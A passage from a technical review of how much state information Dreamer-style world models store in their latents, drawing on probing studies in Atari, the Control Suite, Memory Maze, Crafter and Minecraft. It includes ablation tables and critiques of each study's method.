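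For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on 55 Atari games. They kept every prediction network but stopped the gradient of either the image loss or the reward loss before it reached the latent. Their preferred metric, the clipped record mean, divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over the games. The median in the table is relative to a professional gamer's scores, and the last column counts a difference of less than 5 per cent as a tie.

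| DreamerV2 version | Clipped record mean | Median relative to gamer | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | |
| No reward gradients | 0.24 | 1.68 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients, but did about as well as before without reward gradients. Hafner and colleagues suggest that representations not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Removing reward gradients did lower the mean score relative to the gamer from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games dominate that mean, and removing layer normalisation (a routine technique for stabilising training) lowered it by a similar amount without affecting the clipped record mean.

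The version without reward gradients also contains a probe result, although the paper does not present it as one. Once the gradient stops at the latent, the reward head is a probe, because it learns to predict a quantity from a representation it can't change. DreamerV2's actor and critic learn from this head's predictions, so the agent's nearly unchanged score implies that a small network could predict the reward well enough from a latent trained without reward gradients. Similarly, the decoder becomes a pixel probe in the version without image gradients. Its reconstruction error would show how much of the image a latent trained on rewards retains, but the ablation reports only game scores.

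Those scores are weak evidence about which simulator variables the latent contains. As with PlaNet, an agent can score high even if its latent omits much of the simulator's state. A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent that rarely finds a reward collects poor training data. Hafner and colleagues say that reward-only training may need more experience. MuZero, a planning agent that DeepMind published in 2019, supports this. It learns its model from task-specific quantities such as reward and value, without reconstructing images, and plays Atari very well, but the original version trained on 20 billion frames, compared with 200 million for DreamerV2.

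Three works from 2026 that keep the RSSM confirm that control does not require pixel reconstruction. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes DreamerV3's decoder and trains a linear map from the latent to the encoder's features of the current image. Its agent is competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, trains 1.59 times as fast, and does substantially better when the important objects are tiny. *New paper* (Zenke Lab, 2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which predicts the next internal representation instead of the image and matches a reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter. Reconstruction may still have an advantage when the agent explores before it has a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares DreamerV3 with two decoder-free versions in that setting, and reconstruction generally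 does best when the agent first attempts a task. These comparisons all measure task success, so they don't show which simulator variables the latents contain.

### Joint positions under visual distractors

A moving background is a hard test for a model that learns by reconstruction. If a video fills three quarters of the image and typically differs by 0.1 from the best fixed background, ignoring it would add about 46 nats per step to PlaNet's loss, nearly eight times as much as ignoring the small object above. The loss therefore favours encoding the video, even though it is irrelevant to the task.

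Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, measured how much this hurts Dreamer and proposed a remedy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task.) Their model splits the latent into two RSSMs, one that receives the agent's actions and one that evolves without them. The decoder uses both, but the agent acts only on the first. The loss penalizes information in the first part more heavily than in the second, by a factor of eight in their robot experiments. Anything that moves independently of the actions therefore incurs a smaller penalty in the second part, where the agent can ignore it.

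The table shows their results on the Control Suite, averaged over three tasks and five runs. TIA (Task Informed Abstractions, 2021) is an earlier extension of Dreamer that also separates signal from noise. In the third row, the background video also disturbs a sensor that affects the reward.

| Images | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 801 | 849 | 770 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 |
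| Video background, noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 |
| Video background, shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 |

Dreamer has the highest score on clean images and loses almost three quarters of it when a video plays behind the robot. This drop is consistent with the video displacing the robot's state from the latent, but it isn't enough to establish that. The latent may still have contained the joint angles in a form the actor couldn't easily use, or the dynamics model may have failed because it had to predict a video.

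These tests may also have been too easy. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that earlier work, including TIA and Denoised MDPs, used the same background video in every training episode. Given the split between latent and decoder described above, a model could store much of a repeated video in its weights and use the latent only to track the current point in the video. Using a new video in each episode would prevent this. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) is also less favourable to the Denoised MDP, describing its performance under distraction as moderate and more variable.

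Wang and colleagues also looked at the latents more directly, in a modified version of RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. They added flickering lights, a shaking camera and a large television that plays natural videos. The agent has to press a button that turns the television picture green. To see what each part of the latent held, they varied one part, kept the other fixed and decoded the result. The fixed part still contributes to the decoded image, so the robot can appear there even if the varied part holds no information about it. Wang and colleagues therefore tell readers to look only at what changes between frames.

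By this test, Dreamer's single latent tracked everything in the scene, including the television programme. TIA failed to separate out any of the distractors. The action-dependent part of the Denoised MDP tracked the arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the screen, and the other part tracked the programme, the lighting and the camera movement.

Wang and colleagues then tested how well each encoder helped predict the arm's nine joint positions. They compared encoders from the Denoised MDP, Dreamer, TIA and contrastive image training, plus one with no pretraining. The data came from five controllers of different skill, one of them random, with 100 episodes each. They put a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on top of each encoder and trained it on between 5,000 and 150,000 labelled images. The Denoised MDP encoder gave the lowest final error across a wide range of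 training set sizes, learned fastest and overfitted less on small sets.

Wang and colleagues trained the encoder together with the new network instead of probing a frozen latent, so the errors measure how good a starting point each encoder is for learning joint positions. An encoder that had discarded some of this information could recover it from the image during training. The encoders in the main comparison also take a single frame, so the test does not cover what $h_t$ remembers. The paper plots the errors as curves, which makes the gap between Dreamer and the Denoised MDP hard to quantify.

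A result with TIA shows that this error can be a poor measure of what the latent contains. TIA has one encoder for signal and one for noise, and predicting the simulator's state from both outputs gave a much larger error than using the signal encoder's output alone. Adding inputs can't remove information, so the increase must come from the difficulty of learning from them.

Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues drew test images at random from the same episodes as the training images. The largest training set contains on average 300 of the 1,001 frames in each episode, so most test frames have a close neighbour in it. The smallest set contains about ten frames per episode and is much less affected. All encoders benefited from the same overlap, so their ranking may well hold, but the absolute errors for the larger sets are probably lower than they would be on new episodes.

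## 2022 to 2025: remembering walls and objects that are out of view

A robot's joints are nearly always in view, so a latent state can encode them without long-term memory. A wall that the agent passed a minute ago is harder to encode. Gregor and colleagues decoded maps of unseen boxes from SimCore in 2019 but did not release their data or code. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) turned the idea into a public test and ran it on Dreamer's world model.

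Their environment, Memory Maze, generates a new random maze for every episode, with three coloured objects in the smallest mazes (9 by 9 tiles) and six in the largest (15 by 15). The agent receives a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels, and the colour of the image's border shows which object to find next. Touching that object earns a reward of 1 and changes the border to a new colour. The walls and objects never move within an episode, so an agent that remembers them can walk straight to each target instead of searching every time. The agent also has to keep track of its own position over time, whereas in DeepMind Lab the skyline helps it work out where it is.

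### How the test works

For the smallest and largest mazes, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps each and kept 1,000 walks for evaluation. A scripted controller moved the agent to random points, with some noise in its actions. They avoided recording a trained agent because its behaviour might favour some models over others. Each recording has its own maze, so a probe can't score well in evaluation by memorising the training mazes. The recordings also include the true wall layout and the true positions of the agent and objects.

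They trained DreamerV2's world model on the images and actions, with the deterministic state enlarged from 600 to 2,048 units, and then froze it. Each probe was an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units that took the concatenation of $h_t$ and $z_t$ (3,072 numbers) as input. One probe classified every tile of the maze as wall or floor, and another predicted where each object lay relative to the agent. Only the last 500 steps of each recording counted towards the score, because the agent spends the first half exploring and can't remember walls it hasn't seen yet.

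Pasukonis and colleagues compare the models with a constant baseline, a no-memory baseline and a supervised oracle. The no-memory baseline uses image features from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress single images, here into 32 numbers. The supervised oracle feeds the same kind of features into a GRU and trains the whole network on the probe's loss. Its score indicates how much of the probed information a similar network can store when trained specifically to do so.

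### Carrying the recurrent state across training batches

DreamerV2 trains on sequences of 48 steps, or 12 seconds of play in Memory Maze. Each sequence normally starts with the recurrent state set to zero, so the network never has a memory older than 12 seconds during training. At test time it runs through a full 1,000-step episode, so most of its states have a longer history than any in training.

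Truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT) changes the starting point. Pasukonis and colleagues replay each recording in order and start sequence $k+1$ from the state in which sequence $k$ ended:

$$h_0^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{stopgrad}\big(h_{48}^{(k)}\big)$$

The whole latent state carries over, although the formula shows only the deterministic part. "Stopgrad" means the values pass across the boundary but the gradient does not, which keeps the computation per training step about the same.

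Suppose the agent sees a red object at step 10 and returns to it at step 200, the eighth step of the fifth sequence. If the starting state of that sequence still encodes the object, the model can predict the image better, so the gradient trains the network to keep such information for those eight steps and then use it. The gradient can't reach back to step 10 to improve how the network first stored the object, or to the three sequences in between to improve how it kept the object. TBTT therefore relies on the network generalising from keeping information over short stretches to keeping it over long ones. Without TBTT, retaining information for more than 48 steps can never lower the training loss.

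### How much of the maze the latent holds

The table gives the probe scores. The number in brackets is the share of the gap between the no-memory baseline and the supervised oracle that each model closes, calculated from the published means. Lower scores are better in the object columns, which give mean squared error.

| Representation | Walls 9×9 (%) | Walls 15×15 (%) | Objects 9×9 | Objects 15×15 |
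|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 80.8 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| No-memory baseline | 84.1 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM | 89.0 (31%) | 80.0 (13%) | 8.3 (53%) | 39.5 (36%) |
| VAE and GRU, with TBTT | 90.0 (38%) | 80.2 (15%) | 7.8 (56%) | 34.9 (45%) |
| RSSM, with TBTT | 94.0 (63%) | 80.5 (18%) | 6.2 (65%) | 33.8 (48%) |
| Supervised oracle | 99.7 | 88.5 | 0.3 | 9.2 |

Carrying the state over with TBTT doubles the RSSM's improvement over the no-memory probe on the small maze's walls. The no-memory probe gets about 13 of 81 tiles wrong, the ordinary RSSM 9, and the RSSM with TBTT 5. On the large maze, the no-memory probe gets 48 of 225 tiles wrong and the RSSM with TBTT 44, so memory of the previous minutes reduces the error by only four tiles.

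The supervised oracle still gets 26 tiles wrong on the large maze, perhaps partly because the agent hasn't been everywhere. The large mazes have nine rooms, and the recordings last 1,000 steps, a quarter of a normal episode at that size. Some of the missing walls may therefore be "never inferable" rather than forgotten. The bracketed shares account for this because the oracle uses the same recordings, but the oracle isn't a strict upper limit for an RSSM, which has a different architecture.

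The no-memory baseline may be too weak. It compresses each image to 32 numbers, while the RSSM's $z_t$ alone has 1,024 binary entries. If the VAE discards details of the walls in view, some of the RSSM's lead comes from encoding the current image better. The gain from TBTT doesn't have this problem, because both versions of the RSSM have the same encoder architecture and inputs. This gain is the strongest evidence in the table that the latent retains information about walls seen earlier.

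Pasukonis and colleagues also take the RSSM's lead over the VAE and GRU as a sign that the stochastic bottleneck helps the network learn to remember. That comparison is less controlled, because the VAE learns its image features separately, ignoring the order of the frames, while the RSSM trains its encoder together with the recurrent network. This difference in training could also explain the lead of four percentage points.

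### What the probe contributed

Linear probes did poorly on the walls. Accuracy rose with each added layer up to four, and further layers gained little. The map has a fixed orientation that the agent can't infer from first-person images, so Pasukonis and colleagues gave the probe the agent's true position and direction along with the latent. The probe then has to turn and shift whatever the latent encodes to fit the map. A linear probe can't do that, since it can only add the effect of the position to that of the latent, so its failure was almost inevitable. An RSSM could hold a map centred on the agent that a linear probe could read perfectly, and still fail this test. Predicting the surrounding walls in the agent's own frame would show whether it does hold such a map.

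Pasukonis and colleagues also trained the four-layer probe on an RSSM with random weights, and it scored only marginally better than the constant baseline's 80.8 per cent. The probe therefore can't extract the walls from just any recurrent activations. But the untrained network's image encoder is also random, and the probe's score seems to be below even the no-memory baseline, so the probe apparently failed on walls in plain view. A stricter control would connect a trained encoder to an untrained recurrent network.

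Because the wall probe receives the agent's true position, its score doesn't test whether the latent encodes where the agent is. The object probe may not receive the position, in which case its score would also depend on whether the latent encodes it. The published protocol describes the position as an input to the probe in general, but the only stated reason for including it concerns the walls, and the object scores look too poor for a probe that had it.

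The average squared distance between two random points in a square of side $L$ is $L^2/3$, which is 27 for the small maze and 75 for the large one. The constant baseline's errors of 23.9 and 64.8 are close to this, so the error is probably a squared distance in tiles. If the agent and the objects are spread over the maze in the same way, half of the baseline's error comes from not knowing where the object is and half from not knowing where the agent is. A probe that had the agent's exact position and direction but no information about the objects could always guess the middle of the maze and get an error of about 12 in the small maze and 32 in the large one. The no-memory probe's errors are higher, at 17.2 and 56.2, so it probably did not have the agent's position.

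If so, the latent can lower the object error just by encoding where the agent is. On the large maze, the best RSSM's error of 33.8 is no better than accurate self-localisation would give. On the small maze, accurate self-localisation plus the objects in the current view would give an error of about 9, if the view removes the same proportion of the error as it does for the no-memory baseline. The ordinary RSSM's error is 8.3, and only the version with TBTT, at 6.2, is clearly below 9. Self-localisation is a form of memory other than memory of objects. The dataset also contains the objects' positions in maze coordinates, so a researcher could separate the two forms by giving the probe the agent's position and having it predict the objects' positions, as for the walls.

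### Training the agent on the probe's loss

Pasukonis and colleagues also trained agents to play the game, with 100 million steps and five runs for each maze size. For comparison, one person experienced with first-person games played ten episodes per size. The other main baseline was IMPALA, a model-free agent with an LSTM for memory. Scores are the number of targets found per episode. The top row is for an agent that receives the full map and always takes the shortest path.

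| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path with full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| DreamerV2 with TBTT | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| DreamerV2 with TBTT and probe loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

In the last row, unlike in usual probing, the object probe's gradient flows back into the RSSM, which directly trains the world model to encode where the objects are. On the 11 by 11 maze, this raises the score from 31.4 to 44.5, which closes half the gap to the shortest-path agent and matches the human player's score. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory limits the agent's performance.

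The network is the same size in both versions, so on this maze the RSSM always had enough capacity for the object positions, but the ordinary loss did not make it store them in a form the actor could use. This fits the role of reconstruction described in the previous section, since an object behind three walls affects no pixels until the agent returns to it. Pasukonis and colleagues offer a related explanation for IMPALA's lead on the large mazes, speculating that model-free training keeps only what matters for the task, whereas Dreamer's world model stores as much as it can and so can't retain it for as long.

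The gain may not come entirely from better memory. The added loss trains the latent to encode the direction and distance to every object, including those in view, and an actor can use this information directly to steer. Applying the loss only to visible objects would show how much of the gain comes from making this information easier to use. On the largest maze, the agent still finds only 14.7 targets, fewer than IMPALA and about a fifth of the human's score. Either the RSSM can't hold six objects and nine rooms even with the added loss, or object positions are not enough without a memory of the walls between them.

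On the smallest maze, the agent with TBTT plays almost perfectly, although the probe on the same type of model has a typical object error of about 2.5 tiles (the square root of 6.2). The agent's model and the probed model learned from different data, so the agent's latents may be more accurate. Squaring the errors also gives a few large mistakes a lot of weight. A model's memory can be good enough for the task even when its probe score looks mediocre.

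### Object colours that change during a rollout

The maze probes read the latent while images keep arriving. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022) tested whether DreamerV2's world model still remembers objects when it updates its latent without images. They used BringBackShapes, a two-dimensional arena in which the agent sees only its surroundings and pushes objects of five shapes and five colours into a goal area. They gave the model 15 frames, had it predict 35 more from a fixed sequence of actions, and decoded five such rollouts. The shapes became distorted, and in some rollouts an object changed colour.

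Jain and colleagues trace the problem to the GRU, which updates each coordinate of $h_t$ by blending the old value with a new candidate value $c_t$. For a single coordinate,

$$h_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,c_t$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Even with a gate of 0.05 at every step, the original value's weight falls to $0.95^{35}$, or about 17 per cent, after 35 steps. Variational sparse gating (VSG) addresses this by drawing each gate as 0 or 1, so the network either copies a value exactly or replaces it. A binary gate that opens 5 per cent of the time would also preserve a value over 35 steps in only about 17 per cent of cases, but the preserved value would be exact, and training can make the gates of some coordinates open very rarely. Rollouts with VSG kept the objects' colours and locations.

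The evidence is a visual comparison of decoded rollouts, without a count of how often the colours changed. It also does not show what changed inside the model. The prior samples a new $z_t$ at every step, so a colour encoded there could switch between samples even if $h_t$ still held the right one. Or the latent may have drifted to a region where the decoder renders the same information differently. A colour probe on $h_t$ at each step of the rollout could distinguish these cases.

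Jain and colleagues also built a version with no separate deterministic state. Every coordinate of its latent is a Gaussian sample, and binary gates control which ones are redrawn. This agent was competitive with DreamerV2 on the Control Suite and clearly better than PlaNet's purely stochastic model, though it did not do well in the larger arenas. The PlaNet paper had credited the deterministic path with the model's memory. The new result suggests that memory needs some way to copy a value forward unchanged, and that the deterministic path is one way to do this.

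### Later world models in the same mazes

In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) introduced Recall to Imagine (R2I), an agent that replaces DreamerV3's GRU with structured state-space layers. These layers, which are not RSSMs despite the similar name, are built around a linear recurrence, $x_n = \bar{A}x_{n-1} + \bar{B}u_n$, where $u_n$ is the layer's input and the matrix $\bar{A}$ is initialized to preserve a long history of inputs.

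In Dreamer, $h_t$ both carries information to the next step and feeds the decoder and the other prediction heads. R2I uses a separate hidden state, $x_t$, for the first purpose and keeps $h_t$ only for the second. In memory-intensive tasks, policy learning could break down when the actor received $h_t$ and $z_t$, but it worked with $x_t$ and $z_t$. Probing only $h_t$ in R2I could therefore miss much of the agent's memory.

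The design also bears on where Dreamer stores memory. Samsami and colleagues removed $h_t$ from the input of the posterior, so that $z_t$ depends only on the current image. The same change to DreamerV3 did not reduce its performance on a range of tasks. The recurrent state $h_t$ must then hold all of the modified agent's memory, and the unmodified agent seems to gain little from being able to store some in $z_t$ as well. The probes in Memory Maze don't settle this for DreamerV2, because they read $h_t$ and $z_t$ only together.

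Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) report the newest scores in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. TWISTER, an earlier agent by two of them, uses a transformer instead of the GRU. The agents trained for 100 million steps, except where the table gives 400 million.

| Agent | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with TBTT | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
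| TWISTER | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, 400 million steps, with test-time training | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

DreamerV3 scores within two points of DreamerV2 on every maze, so the changes between the two versions did not noticeably improve this kind of memory. R2I beats the human player on all but the largest maze, where the best agent score is now 54.1, about 80 per cent of the human's 67.7.

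That result comes from an agent that continues to train while it plays. At each step, Burchi and colleagues update the world model, actor and critic on a mixture of the current episode and old training data, keeping the encoder and decoder frozen. They restore the original weights before the next episode. The method takes about 39 minutes per episode on the largest maze. To rule out the extra computation as the cause, they ran the same number of updates on old data alone in a simplified two-dimensional maze. DreamerV3 went from 46.2 to 47.0 with old data alone, and to 185.0 when the updates included the current episode.

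Test-time training stores part of the agent's memory of the maze in its weights, which complicates probing. The network that produces the latents changes during an episode, so a probe fitted on latents from one maze may not work on another. The latent may also contain no information about an unseen room until the agent walks towards it and the adapted weights predict what comes next. A probe could therefore fail even if the agent navigates the maze well.

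### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

A probe can succeed even if the agent does not use the information that the probe finds. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, instead looked for the smallest set of weights with which the agent can still do its task. The method uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps some parameters and removes the rest. Subnetworks (circuits) with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters retained full task performance. In the smallest DreamerV3, with 12 million parameters, that would be about 19,000. Sobotka also reports that the agent's memory representations are sparse, and that using the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour after training had an average success rate of 90 per cent.

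Unlike the maze probes, the edits show that changing the circuit changes what the agent does. The figure of 0.16 per cent is harder to interpret. Sobotka found that the circuits emerge early in training and improve undertrained agents when applied to them as masks. A mask can therefore add ability that the weights alone did not yet provide, so searching for a circuit is partly a form of training. Other circuits may also be sufficient for the same task, and the full agent may spread the same memory over many more weights.

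Researchers also can't tell from a set of weights what the memory contains. A circuit might store an object's position or just the turn to take at the next junction, and the agent could perform equally well with either. Combining the two methods would help. A researcher could use a probe to find the direction in $h_t$ that encodes an object's position, then shift the latent along that direction and check whether the agent walks to the new position.

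## 2021 to 2025: positions, time and inventories in Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter, unlike Memory Maze, changes during an episode, as supplies run down, day turns to night, and the player can alter the map. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game, in which the player gathers food and materials, builds tools and fights off monsters. Each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water or making a stone pickaxe, earns a reward of 1 the first time it happens in an episode. Hafner suggests using the game's true state to evaluate learned representations, and the environment returns most of that state at every step.

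### What Crafter stores and what it draws

Crafter's world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player always starts in the centre. The image shows 9 columns and 7 rows around the player, or 63 of the 4,096 cells. Two rows below show the inventory, including the levels of health, food, water and rest. Each of the 16 inventory entries has a fixed slot with an icon and a digit. According to Hafner's code, a digit covers only 4 by 4 pixels at the agent's resolution, and the agent has to learn to read it.

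After each step, Crafter's code returns the inventory counts, the achievement counts, the player's coordinates and the complete map with its creatures. It does not return the number of steps since the start or the internal counters that drive the vital levels, but a researcher can read these from the running program. The hunger counter, for example, rises by 1 per step while the player is awake. When it passes 25, it resets to zero and the food level falls by one point. While the player is awake, food therefore falls every 26 steps, water every 21 and rest every 31.

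The image partly reveals two of the hidden variables. Cells beyond the edge of the world appear as flat grey, so a player near the edge can tell its exact position along one axis. The view also darkens and brightens over a 300-step cycle and is darkest at step 210. The brightness narrows the time of day to two moments, one as the view darkens and one as it brightens, but doesn't show how many days have passed.

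### Reading position and time from DreamerV3

Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa appear to have published the only probe of a Dreamer agent in Crafter, in *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a project for a University of Tokyo course on world models. They took their method from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which used linear probes to read the coordinates of famous places and the dates of historical figures from a language model.

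Nonaka and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with its default settings. Every 100 steps they recorded an image, the player's coordinates and a time value, for a total of 9,712 samples. They trained ridge regressions and two-layer MLPs with 256 hidden units on a random 80 per cent of the samples, using $h_t$ and $z_t$ separately as inputs. The table gives $R^2$ on the remaining samples. The time column has two scores per row because the paper reports two sets of time probes and labels both as MLPs, although one is presumably linear.

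| Probe input | Position, linear | Position, MLP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t$, step 1.1 | −0.0004 | −0.0010 | −0.0005, −0.0003 |
| $z_t$, step 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.0003, 0.0056 |
| $h_t$, step 1.6 | −0.0034 | −0.0049 | −0.0023, −0.0045 |
| $z_t$, step 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.0009, −0.026 |

The steps are probably in millions. The paper's text gives a total of 16 million, but 9,712 samples taken 100 steps apart cover only about 1 million.

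Even the best position scores are poor in practical terms. The probes on $z_t$ are typically off by 10 to 11 cells, which is more than the width of the agent's view. Always guessing the mean position gives an error of about 12 cells.

Nonaka and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 fails to store useful representations of space and time, but that $z_t$ represents them better than $h_t$ does. They also write that the MLP improved the scores for $h_t$, and take this as a sign that $h_t$ holds the information in a nonlinear form, but their results show no consistent improvement. The linear and MLP scores for $h_t$ are all effectively zero. The MLP's position scores are slightly lower than the linear ones at both checkpoints, and the time scores differ by about 0.002 at most, in no consistent direction.

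### Why the deterministic state scored zero

A single image rarely reveals the player's coordinates, so the model has to compute them by adding up every move from the starting point at the centre. Because a move fails when something blocks the way, the model needs to track whether the scenery shifted as well as which movement actions were taken. Only $h_t$ has the history for this, so it should score higher than $z_t$.

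Even imprecise counting would produce a high $R^2$. If the model miscounted by one cell on 1 per cent of steps, in random directions, its typical error after 250 steps would be about $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$ cells. The true positions in this study have a standard deviation of about 12 cells, so $R^2$ would be about 0.98.

Training may not have taught the model to count. Information that a lake lies ten cells to the west helps the model predict the next image, but absolute coordinates on the full map only help it predict when the grey edge will come into view. A low score for $h_t$ would therefore be unsurprising. A score of zero is harder to explain, because the network computes $h_t$ from $z_{t-1}$ and the player moves at most one cell per step. If $z_{t-1}$ scores an $R^2$ of 0.22, $h_t$ should score nearly as high in a normal run.

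The most likely explanation is the way the data were collected. Nonaka and colleagues write that they obtained the latents by passing "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If they had saved only one image in every hundred, they could not have run the model through the images in between. With the state reset before each image, the update becomes

$$h_t = f(0, 0, 0)$$

which is the same vector for every sample, so no probe could read anything from it. A probe with a constant input would score about −0.0006 on average with this many samples, because the training and test means differ slightly by chance. The published linear scores are −0.0004 and −0.0034. If the state was instead carried over from one random image to the next, $h_t$ would contain information about an unrelated moment, and the score would again be about zero.

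This procedure may also have lowered the scores for $z_t$, because the encoder takes both $h_t$ and the image as inputs. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues explain in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that DreamerV3 stores latent states with its recorded experience and starts each training sequence from them. During training, the encoder therefore receives an empty history mostly at the start of an episode, when the player is standing on grass in the centre of the map. If it receives an empty history with an image from the middle of an episode, its output may not resemble its normal output.

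Some of the 0.22 could come from the grey edge alone. A player who can see the western or eastern edge is about 30 cells from the centre, so these frames account for a large share of the variance:

$$\frac{0.22 \times 11.6^2}{30^2} \approx 0.033$$

If 3.3 per cent of frames showed one of these edges, knowing the player's position in those frames and guessing the centre in all others would be enough for an $R^2$ of 0.22. That share is plausible. The published errors for always guessing the mean are 8.5 cells (mean absolute error) and 11.6 cells (root mean squared error), and a gap of that size implies that the player sometimes strays far from the centre. Terrain could add little to the score. The starting area is always grass, so mountains suggest that the player has moved away, but not in which direction.

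The random split of frames may also have inflated the scores, though frames 100 steps apart probably leak less information between the training and test sets than successive frames would. An image-only baseline and a split by episode would show how much of the 0.22 remains.

The study therefore shows that $z_t$ contains a little information about position, possibly only what the map's edge reveals. It doesn't show that $z_t$ represents space better than $h_t$ does, because the $h_t$ given to the probes probably contained no history. Samsami and colleagues tested a modified DreamerV3 that kept all its memory in $h_t$ and performed as well as the original, which is evidence against $z_t$ representing space better.

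### What the time probes were predicting

The zero scores for time may have a different cause, because the paper variously describes the target as the agent's survival time, elapsed time and an "episode count". The model could track elapsed time, but survival time depends on what happens later. If the count is the number of episodes since training began, the model couldn't read it directly from the images or actions, so a score of zero would be the correct result.

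The published errors support the last reading. When a variable is spread evenly over a range of width $N$, always guessing the mean gives a mean absolute error of $N/4$ and a root mean squared error of $N/\sqrt{12}$, a ratio of 0.87. The errors for $h_t$ at the first checkpoint, 65.9 and 75.6, have this ratio and imply a range of about 260. An episode counter sampled at regular intervals would be spread evenly if episode length stayed roughly constant. Elapsed time within an episode would be skewed towards low values, because every episode reaches step 10 but only the longer ones reach step 250.

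A second argument is that a linear probe given only the daylight level would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.8 if the target were elapsed time, spread evenly over the first 260 steps. Daylight changes the colour of nearly every pixel in the view, so the reconstruction loss strongly favours encoding it in the latent state. It is hard to see how $z_t$ could contain some information about position but none about elapsed time. Unless the recorded values were wrong in some other way, this experiment probably didn't test whether the latent state encodes elapsed time.

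### Inventories in Crafter

Nonaka and colleagues did not probe the inventory, and there seems to be no published probe of inventory counts in a Dreamer latent for either Crafter or Minecraft. The latent probably holds the counts in Crafter, given how the training loss works. A count can stay on screen for hundreds of steps, and continuing to encode an unchanged digit adds almost nothing to the loss. Under PlaNet's squared loss, drawing the wrong digit would add 7.5 nats at every step if the two digits differed in five pixels at full contrast. DreamerV3 weights its losses differently, but a wrong digit should still add more to the loss than encoding the right one.

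The agent's success at the game is weaker evidence. DreamerV3 earns an average reward of 11.7 per episode, compared with 14.3 for human experts, and it can't reach that score without making tools. But trying to make a tool without the materials only wastes a step, so an agent can keep trying until it works. Its latent state may encode that it has some wood but not how much.

A successful inventory probe on ordinary data would also prove little, because a network trained on the image alone could read the same digits. A better test would check whether the model predicts how the counts change. Suppose a player carrying three pieces of wood and two of stone stands next to a table and makes a stone pickaxe, which uses up one of each. In an open-loop rollout with this action, the probe should read two pieces of wood, one of stone and a new pickaxe from the latent, although no image has shown this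 result. The test should also include attempts to make the pickaxe away from a table, where the counts should stay the same.

### Minecraft, where the decoder already reads the inventory

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 receives the inventory and the vital levels as lists of numbers, so it doesn't have to read small digits. Hafner and colleagues encode these lists with a three-layer MLP and train a second three-layer MLP, the decoder, to reconstruct them from $h_t$ and $z_t$. Because the decoder already outputs the inventory, anyone with a trained agent could compare that output with the true counts without training a new network.

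The precision of this readout should depend on the size of the count. Before encoding a number $x$, and again before comparing the reconstruction with it, DreamerV3 applies

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

The loss is half the squared difference between the transformed values. Mistaking one diamond for none adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.24$ nats per step, whereas mistaking 64 blocks of stone for 63 adds about 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the latent to distinguish between none and one, but puts almost no pressure on it to encode the exact size of a large stack. A researcher who measured the error in raw counts might conclude that the model represents its inventory poorly, even though large stacks account for nearly all of the error.

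Even a rare item is worth encoding. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to finding a diamond at a given step, finding one produces a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats. DreamerV3 weights the encoder's KL term by 0.1, so the encoder receives a one-time penalty of about 0.9 nats. The lower reconstruction error offsets this within four steps.

All ten of the DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. They had to work through a sequence of 12 items to get there, which might suggest a good memory. However, the inventory input shows much of the agent's progress. An agent that has an iron pickaxe in its inventory doesn't need to remember making it. Success at this task therefore says little about whether the latent holds the variables that are missing from the inputs:

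- Coordinates. Each world is new and practically endless, so a probe should predict the displacement from the starting point. Height is a separate question, because it matters for finding diamonds and the scenery gives clues to it.
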